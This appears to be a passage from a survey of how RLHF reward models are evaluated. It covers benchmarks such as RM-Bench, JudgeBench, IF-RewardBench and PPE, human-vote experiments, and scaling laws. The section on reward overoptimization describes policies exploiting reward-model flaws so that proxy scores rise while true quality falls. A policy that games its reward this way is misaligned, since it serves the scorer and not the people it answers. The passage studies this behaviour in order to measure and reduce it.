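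Each answer comes in three styles: brief, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons the styles match, in the three "easy" ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong answer does. The best reward model overall in 2024, an earlier Skywork model, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%, so it gave the more elaborate wrong answer the higher score most of the time. RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, but only its 129 chat prompts test for factual errors in ordinary conversation.

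*JudgeBench* also removes differences in style, by pairing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The largest group, 154 of the 350 pairs, comes from exam questions that test knowledge.

The table shows how the Skywork reward models did on these tests and on two domains of RewardBench 2, in per cent:

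| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 77 | 38 | 42 | 67 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 74 | 42 | 54 | 70 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 58 | 40 | 55 | 68 |
| V2, Llama 3B | 76 | 46 | 68 | 69 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77 | 46 | 68 | 70 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 80 | 49 | 70 | 73 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 85 | 66 | 87 | 80 |
| V2, Llama 8B, 40M version | 88 | 68 | 94 | 83 |

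The improvement is especially large on hard style comparisons, where the earlier models in the team's comparison scored between 42% and 63%. Separate experiments with the same base model suggest that much of the improvement comes from the data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on the older Skywork collection and reports an average of 66.9% on RM-Bench, with 42.4% on hard comparisons. When Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on their curated pairs, the average was 86.1%.

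The JudgeBench results are also strong but need more careful interpretation. On the knowledge pairs, the two largest Llama versions scored 77% and 80%, ahead of the 68% scored by o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. However, JudgeBench tests language models on each pair twice, once in each order, and counts inconsistent choices as wrong. Reward models can't lose points this way because they score each answer separately. Over all four subjects, o3-mini at its highest setting (86%) and the combined panel of language models that had labelled the Skywork data (88%) still did better than the two Llama versions.

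A much smaller dataset can also produce good reward models. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the 40,000 pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference and report scores of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about the same as Skywork's Qwen3 8B version. In the Skywork team's comparison of datasets, training on HelpSteer3 gave 70.4% and 62.7% on these benchmarks, so the base model and training recipe must account for a good part of the scores.

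### Why did Llama 8B learn so much more than Qwen3 8B?

The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the Llama version scored 66% on precise instructions and the Qwen3 version scored 49%. With 160 prompts, that 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The Llama version also led by 17 points on hard style comparisons.

Llama 3B did no better than Qwen3 4B, so a general advantage of the Llama family cannot explain Llama 8B's lead over Qwen3 8B. Size does not explain it either, because going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised Qwen3's score on precise instructions by only 3 points, while going from 3 to 8 billion raised Llama's by 20. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, Gemma 2 9B came closer to Llama 8B than Qwen3 8B did. On RewardBench 2, however, it averaged 78%, the same as Qwen3 8B and 6 points below Llama 8B.

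Llama 3.1 8B may be a better starting point. In the Allen Institute's experiments, it also scored higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on precise instructions when trained on either dataset alone, but not on both together.

The curation process could also have favoured Llama 3.1 8B. The pipeline searches for pairs similar to those that the current reward model gets wrong, then uses the best reward model to decide which pairs to keep. If that reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B, the data would suit that base model's weaknesses. Repeating the curation with a reward model built on Qwen would test this, but the team reports no such experiment.

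The best version's score is a poor guide to how well the same data would work with another base model. Six of the seven base models trained on the 26 million pairs scored below 50% on following precise instructions, not far above the older public reward models. A better benchmark score also does not remove every bias, since the Llama version still penalised hedging in tests by Fein and colleagues.

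### Overlap with the test sets

Skywork has had a contamination problem before. According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, showed that the first Skywork collection accidentally overlapped with that benchmark through the Magpie dataset. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs for the second release. RewardBench scores then rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the Llama version and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the Gemma version, so the overlap may have contributed little to the earlier scores.

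For the new collection, the team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a test prompt. It later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five, had a language model review the matches, and found no further contamination. Such searches can miss paraphrased or translated test questions, and they cannot show whether scores on the benchmarks the team used to track progress influenced its design choices.

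Contamination can also enter through the base model. Llama 3.1 came out before RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, so its pretraining cannot have included their answer pairs, though it may have included some of the older questions they reuse. The risk is greater for newer base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination of language models has worsened sharply and now affects base models as well as later training.

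### Policies trained with the new reward models

The team also ran RLHF with the new reward models, on difficult prompts chosen from its own preference data. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks of chat and instruction following:

| Reward model used | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
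| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Developer's own chat model, for comparison | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The Llama-based reward model gave the best result even for the Qwen policy. The Allen Institute, by contrast, found that a policy did worse with reward models from another lineage, though its study measured a broader set of skills, including mathematics and factual knowledge. The four benchmarks here use language models as graders, so the gains could partly reflect preferences that the graders share with the models that labelled the training data.

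The team tested the reward models against human judgements on held-out pairs, but people did not judge the trained policies. The V2 Llama 8B model agreed with the human judgements on 81.2% of pairs and the Qwen3 4B model on 75.6%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the curated data taught the reward models to predict careful human judgements. But the team assembled the test itself, and its annotators' standards may resemble those behind the training labels.

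Outside researchers can test the reward models, and the Allen Institute's results for the Llama version match Skywork's own. The data is harder to check because Skywork's 2025 announcement links to the models, code and technical report but not to SynPref-40M. Without the pairs, nobody else can repeat the search for overlap or find out which of the 26 million taught the Llama model to follow precise instructions.

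## IF-RewardBench: ranking answers by the constraints they meet

The precise-instructions test in RewardBench 2 adds one checkable constraint to each prompt. Real requests often contain several, and a short program can't check some of them, such as a formal tone. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and LLM judges on 842 instructions, which average more than five constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 language models. The best reward model ranked the answers only slightly better than chance.

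### Labelling every constraint

The instructions come from 14 existing benchmarks, users of real applications and a language model that added constraints to simple requests. In 202 of them, the answer must also respect earlier turns of a conversation. Another 247 include a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and takes priority over the user's messages. The constraints range from writing a fixed number of lines to playing Churchill near the end of the Second World War. Some are conditional, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

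For each instruction, one language model wrote eight answers. The team split the instruction into a checklist. Two annotators judged each answer against every item, and a third person settled disagreements. When a benchmark came with a checking program, the team used that instead.

One answer outranks another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. If $j_{vk}$ is 1 when answer $v$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

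$$v \succ u \iff j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } j_{vk} > j_{uk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

Suppose the instruction is to explain why the sky is blue in two sentences, without the word "light" and in a pirate's voice:

| Answer | Two sentences | Avoids "light" | Pirate's voice | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.8 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 2.3 |
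| C | No | No | Yes | 0.4 |

Answer A outranks both B and C. The benchmark doesn't rank B against C, because B meets more constraints but lacks the pirate's voice that C has. The rule therefore requires no judgement about which constraint matters more.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well a judge's ranking matches these pairs. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} - \text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{all ranked pairs}}$$

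The reward model in the example correctly ranks A above C but wrongly ranks B above A. Its correlation is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, the average result of guessing. If C had met only the two-sentence limit, the correct ranking would also place B above C. The reward model would then have two of three pairs right and a correlation of (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a fully reversed one scores −1. Wen and colleagues use a version called $\tau_b$ that adjusts for ties.

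Annotators also reviewed the ranked pairs and removed the ambiguous ones. They dropped a pair if both answers broke the same constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly, or if the answers differed greatly in writing quality. They kept 9,145 pairs, about 71%.

### People, LLM judges and reward models

The benchmark has two tasks. In one, the judge receives the checklist and marks each item as met or not, and an answer's score is the share of items marked as met. In the other, the judge has no checklist. LLM judges then compare the answers two at a time, while ordinary reward models score each answer as usual. These are some of the average correlations:

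| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | – | 0.133 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 70B | – | 0.124 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B | – | 0.081 |
| RRM, 32B | – | 0.072 |
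| RM-R1, Qwen 32B | – | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM, 72B | – | 0.050 |
| InternLM2-Reward, 20B | – | 0.040 |
| M-Prometheus, 14B | – | 0.020 |

The last eight are models trained specifically to judge answers. Among them, RRM, RM-R1 and M-Prometheus write out a judgement instead of only giving a score. None of the eight has a correlation above 0.2. If there are no ties, a model with a correlation of 0.133 ranks about 57% of pairs correctly, and one with 0.513 ranks about 76% correctly.

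People and Gemini 3 Pro had the checklist, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the reward models. Gemini 3 Flash without a checklist is a fairer comparison, and it still does far better than any reward model.

Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalise poorly. The scores support this, but some of the gap may reflect how capable the underlying language models are. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge without a checklist, had a correlation of 0.000, while Skywork's reward model, built on the same model, reached 0.133. Training on preferences evidently made it better at ranking answers by how well they follow instructions, though not enough to match a much stronger language model.

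Other papers report better results. *Skill-RM*, which came out after the benchmark, gives a judge a written evaluation procedure and tools it can consult when needed. This raised the open model Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.411 to 0.524 on the task without a checklist, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's. *IF-CRITIC* (2026) trains a language model to check answers against checklists written by another trained model, and reports better evaluations than Gemini 3 Pro's.

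### Does having a single author explain the low scores?

The same language model wrote all the answers to an instruction, so reward models can't use a better model's style to pick the better answer, as they could on PRISM. Length doesn't help either, because the better answer is the longer one in 49% of pairs and the average lengths are 1,276 and 1,248 characters.

This probably accounts for part of the difference between these results and the same models' higher scores on broad benchmarks, though the team did not test this. A direct test would have the same reward models rank different authors' answers to the same instructions.

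The design can't be the whole explanation, because RewardBench 2 also uses a single author for each of its precise-instruction prompts. When Wen and colleagues ran that test, Skywork's Llama model picked the right answer out of four 64% of the time. It must therefore have ranked at least 64% of the pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, and probably many more, compared with about 57% on IF-RewardBench. The remaining difference presumably comes from IF-RewardBench's instructions, which have more constraints, and more kinds of them, and from having to rank answers that may all break at least one constraint.

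Conflicts between system prompts and user requests explain another part. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The correct answer follows the system prompt, but most judges prefer the one that follows the user's request. On the 50 instructions from the source that contains most of these conflicts, Skywork's model had a correlation of −0.489, so it usually ranked the answers in the wrong order. Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini did better than chance.

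These failures show that a reward model hasn't learned a convention about whose instructions take priority, not that it can't detect whether an answer meets a constraint. Leaving out the 50 instructions would raise the Skywork model's average from 0.13 to about 0.18, which is still low.

### Which constraints are hard to judge

LLM judges were best at checking numbers and formats and worst at checking constraints on style and situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. Whether an answer sounds like Churchill, for example, is partly a matter of opinion, and Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no judgement may not suit such constraints. Conditional constraints and tasks with several steps were harder than simple lists of requirements.

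Rankings were also less accurate when there were more constraints and when conversations had four or more turns. Answers from stronger language models were harder to rank, probably because they contain fewer mistakes and differ less from one another. This is a problem for RLHF, because a reward model that can rank a policy's early answers may become less reliable as the policy improves.

The judges' main weakness is noticing violations. IF-RewardBench measures this with the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. On violated constraints, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681, compared with 0.744 for people, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.496 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.335. The three models and the people all scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on constraints that the answer met. Those scores mean little because the answers meet about 75% of the constraints, so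 a judge that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85 on met constraints and 0 on violated ones.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found similar trouble when judges had to check just one constraint at a time. Its hard test consists of 1,452 cases on which four language models repeatedly disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's labels, which two other language models decided. People agreed with those labels on 85% of a sample of 160 easy and hard cases.

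Pan and colleagues also report that judges are more accurate when they check each constraint separately than when they check them all at once. Wen and colleagues had their judges check the whole list at once, citing earlier evidence that this works better for reasoning models. The best way to use a checklist may therefore depend on the judge.

Checking constraints separately can also help smaller models. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) compared a reward model trained to judge individual constraints with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and an LLM judge. People had ranked answers that met anywhere from one to all of an instruction's constraints. Among 7-billion-parameter models, the one that judged individual constraints agreed best with the human rankings. This suggests that ordinary reward models are weak partly because they learn a single overall preference, which doesn't record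 which constraint an answer broke.

### Choosing the best of eight answers

To see whether the rankings matter in practice, Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions from an online chat platform. A language model wrote eight answers to each, and annotators marked which constraints each answer met. Fifteen judges then chose the best answer without a checklist. The answers chosen by GPT-5-mini met 85.7% of the constraints on average, and those chosen by Gemini 3 Flash met 85.4%. Skywork's reward model reached 81.7% and the Allen Institute's 80.4%. Llama 3.1 8B, which had ranked answers at chance level on the benchmark, reached 79.6%. The Skywork model was therefore only about two percentage points better than choosing almost at random, while the best LLM judges were about six points better.

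The fifteen judges came in largely the same order on IF-RewardBench as in this test. Kendall's correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the precise-instructions part of RewardBench 2 and two other instruction-following benchmarks. The comparison favours IF-RewardBench, because the test used the benchmark's own labelling procedure to determine which of the eight answers were good. Still, the instructions were new, so the result is good evidence that judges with low scores on the benchmark select answers poorly in practice.

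### Do judgements survive harmless rewording?

A judge should give the same verdict if an answer changes only in wording. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this for LLM judges on 141 instructions with 653 constraints. One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The answer, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree", contains the letter but meets the other constraints. Swapping the two sentences doesn't change which constraints the answer meets.

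The researchers had a language model paraphrase or rearrange the answers, and kept the 201 new versions in which people confirmed that every label still applied. They also varied the judging prompt, for example by listing the constraints in a different order. Finally, they repeated the original test five times with random sampling, to see how often a judge disagreed with itself when nothing had changed. The table shows accuracy and the share of verdicts that changed, in per cent:

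| Judge | Accuracy | Changed between two identical runs | Changed with a new judging prompt | Changed with a reworded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 82.2 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.3 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
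| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

Rewording the answer changed between 3.6% and 7.5% of verdicts across the judges. These changes turned wrong verdicts into right ones about as often as the reverse, so the instability acts more like random noise than bias. More constraints did not make the judges less stable, although they did make ranking less accurate in IF-RewardBench. Most judges changed their verdicts most often on instructions with only two constraints.

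Consistent judges can still be inaccurate, and the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Annotators marked 555 of the 653 constraints as fully met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time, more often than most of the judges tested. The judges detected some violations, but they were especially poor at recognising partly met constraints, which most of them marked as fully met more often than as partly met. This error is more worrying than the random changes, because averaging over repeated judgements doesn't remove it. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to meet constraints only partly.

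Lee and colleagues did not test reward models. In the closest evidence, Revel and colleagues found a small drop in accuracy after rewriting HH-RLHF pairs, but their experiment measured agreement with general preferences rather than specific constraints.

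## Whether reward scores predict what people prefer after training

The only direct way to test whether a reward model produces a policy that people prefer is to train the policy and ask them. This costs far more than running a benchmark, so most researchers replace the people with an LLM judge, an automatic test or a second reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checks it against human votes on policies trained with different reward models.

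### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The researchers chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena, and scored every answer with each reward model. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train nine copies of the Llama model, one on each reward model's pairs, and kept everything else the same.

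For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared answers from the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer. The team converted the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model. On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 38 points wins about 55% of comparisons between them.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval |
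|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (unmodified Llama 3.1 8B) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 1228, so training with the best reward model closed about three quarters of the gap between the small Llama and one almost nine times its size. Policies trained with four of the reward models scored slightly below the untrained one, but the intervals overlap so much that these four may have had no effect. Larger reward models were not reliably better; the largest came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 beat the 20-billion-parameter version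 by 31 points.

Some of the improvement came from style. When the team adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the best policy's lead over the untrained one shrank from 38 points to 32.

### Accuracy on human votes and on checkable answers

PPE has two parts, with 12 metrics and 12 domains in total. The first uses 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 chatbots, and applies seven metrics to seven categories of prompt. The second applies five metrics to five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following, all with answers a program can check.

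Plain pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the final Arena scores. Frick and colleagues reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and those scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, which suggests that a reward model's weakness in one area can worsen the policy trained with it.

How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots overall was almost unrelated to the final scores. A reward model may be able to rank chatbots by recognising each one's style, as the models trained on PRISM often seemed to do, but this doesn't help it compare 16 answers from the same policy.

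Accuracy on checkable answers predicted the votes less well. Its correlation with the Arena scores, calculated from the published results, is about 0.75 for mathematics and 0.60 for the average of the five tests, but only 0.16 for instruction following. All nine reward models judged instruction following poorly, with accuracies of 54% to 64%, so this test was of little use for distinguishing them. Voters may also favour answers that are pleasant but wrong. After the adjustment for style, accuracy on human votes became a slightly worse predictor, while the results for correctness did not change.

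The comparison favours the human-preference part of PPE, because the votes in that part came from the same website as most of the training prompts and all of the final votes. The correlations are also uncertain, as an observed correlation of 0.77 across only nine policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also examined 74 combinations of metric and domain, so some would correlate strongly by chance. The experiment is good evidence that reward models with similar reputations can produce policies that people rate quite differently, but weaker evidence about which metric a developer should trust.

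### Why a few errors can ruin a policy

Pairwise accuracy counts all mistakes equally, regardless of their size or how easily a policy can exploit them. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a phrase that a reward model scores far too high. At most about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by no more than two points. But the phrase appears at least once in 15% of sets of 16 answers, and in 63% of sets of 100. Best-of-N sampling then picks an answer that contains it. Reinforcement learning does more damage, because it makes the phrase more common until most answers contain it.

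*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

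The gold score first rose and then fell. Its path depended on the distance $d$ between the optimised policy and the starting policy:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes the later decline. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

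Illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ show how the gain rises and then falls. With 16 answers, the KL divergence is 1.84, so $d$ is 1.35 and the gain is 1.35 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.35), or 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 when $d$ is 2, at about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, $d$ is 3.16 and the gain falls to 0.66, though the smaller reward model would still score each new pick higher than the last. The researchers proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

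Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then choosing high scores partly selects for noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variance of quality is three times that of the noise in the reward score, 75% of the gain in score is real. Such noise exaggerates the gain but never makes true quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the observed fall to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even when the policy's answers are far too long.

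Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak and reduced the damage, although reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 pairs. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early. The formula also suggests that it helps to collect new preferences and retrain the reward model during RLHF, as Anthropic did roughly every week. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gain.

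The "true" reward in all these experiments came from a model with the same architecture as the models trained to imitate it, and its labels lacked the inconsistency of human choices. The curves therefore show how two reward models' scores diverge under optimisation, and people might start to dislike the answers earlier or later than the "true" reward starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, but it measured quality with GPT-4's judgements, not human votes.

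Users of open datasets would most like to know how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments did not produce an explicit law for this.

### Equally accurate reward models, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) directly tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same data, but swapped the labels on a different share of the pairs for each. They then treated each model as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

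For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained with the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained with the gold standard. If $\pi_0$ scores 2, $\pi$ scores 5 and $\pi^*$ scores 6, training with the substitute produced 75% of the improvement that training with the gold standard did.

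The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. The researchers call this correlation weak, which seems too harsh for these figures, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Public reward models may be harder to compare than these ten, which differed mainly in how many random errors their labels contained, because public models also differ in their base models and consistent biases.

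For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, while for best-of-N sampling it worked better to compare middling answers with poor ones. A policy trained with PPO moves further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model must distinguish good answers from even better ones. Having more answers per prompt also made the test more informative.

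Changing the prompts weakened the correlation, especially for PPO, where even paraphrasing them reduced it. A general benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a reward model for a particular task. Using the policy itself to write the test answers did not consistently strengthen the correlation, so the source of the answers seems to matter less than their quality.

### Scores that lie too close together

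A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still work poorly for training. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, while another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers in the same order, so they are equally accurate. But reinforcement learning uses the differences between scores to adjust how likely each answer is, and the first model's differences are tiny.

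Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread with the reward variance:

$$V = \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to one prompt. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing $V$ by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the score used in training.

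To test this, the team trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM provided the "true" reward, so no people judged the results. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback answers and the policy's own answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table shows some of the reward models after the team put their scores on a common scale:

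| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first two passes through the data, one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM itself. Variance correlated with the early gain in true reward at 0.83, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

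High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model produced the largest increase in the reward model's own score, but that model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because policies trained with imperfect reward models stop improving sooner and may get worse.

The best reward model differed between starting policies, since a reward model may separate one policy's answers well but give another's nearly equal scores. This could help explain why *RewardBench 2* predicted best-of-16 results well across 113 reward models but hardly distinguished the better ones in 17 reinforcement learning runs. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Small gaps between scores cannot explain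 the differences between the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, however, because the DPO training there also used only the order.

### The best-of-N test in RMB

A benchmark can directly test how well a reward model finds the best of several answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,197 prompts from real users, covering 37 situations that call for a helpful answer and 12 that test harmlessness. Fourteen language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4 rated them on a five-point scale. Three people judged a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs.

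In the best-of-N part, each item has one winner and at least two losers. A reward model passes only if it scores the winner above every loser:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} \mathbb{1}\big(r(\text{winner}_i) > r(\text{loser}_{ij})\big)$$

$M$ is the number of items and $P_i$ is the number of losing responses in item $i$. The older Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B ranked 78.1% of the helpfulness pairs correctly but passed 62.7% of the best-of-N items. For the Skywork model based on Gemma 27B, the figures were 65.3% and 47.2%. Few models did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the top ten models, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57.

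The team then had reward models choose the best of five answers to prompts from other benchmarks. They measured the quality of the chosen answers with MixEval, which has reference answers, Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, and AdvBench, a safety test. RMB scores correlated positively with answer quality, while RewardBench scores correlated poorly. The correlation was generally stronger for RMB's best-of-N part than for its pairs. The paper shows the exact values only in charts. The team did not run reinforcement learning or collect human votes on the chosen answers.

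Five of the reward models scored on RMB were also used in the Chatbot Arena experiment, so their RMB scores can be roughly compared with human votes. Policies trained with the two that had the lowest RMB scores, InternLM2 20B and Skywork's Gemma model, both scored 1173. Policies trained with the other three scored 1176, 1189 and 1204. These results broadly agree with RMB's ranking, but five models are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

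### Human votes since 2025

Very few studies have collected new human votes. Even Liu and colleagues did not have people judge the policies trained with Skywork-Reward-V2. Four other studies from 2025 and 2026 include relevant human judgements, but none trains policies with several public reward models and asks people to compare the results.

The closest test of an open dataset on new material uses fiction. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum, with users' votes as labels. The model matched the votes on 78% of new pairs from the same forum, compared with 73% for the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. When 46 crowdworkers compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, they preferred the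 highest-scoring one 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time, while Claude did no better than chance.

The reward model had evidently learned something about fiction by human writers that also applied to fiction by language models. But the advantage was small for a comparison between the highest and lowest of 64 scores, even allowing for differences in readers' taste.

*DualEval* (2026) compared reward scores with human preferences on prompts from a chatbot comparison site. After leaving out ties, it reports how often each of two reward models predicted the winner:

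| Prompts | Pairs | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| General | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

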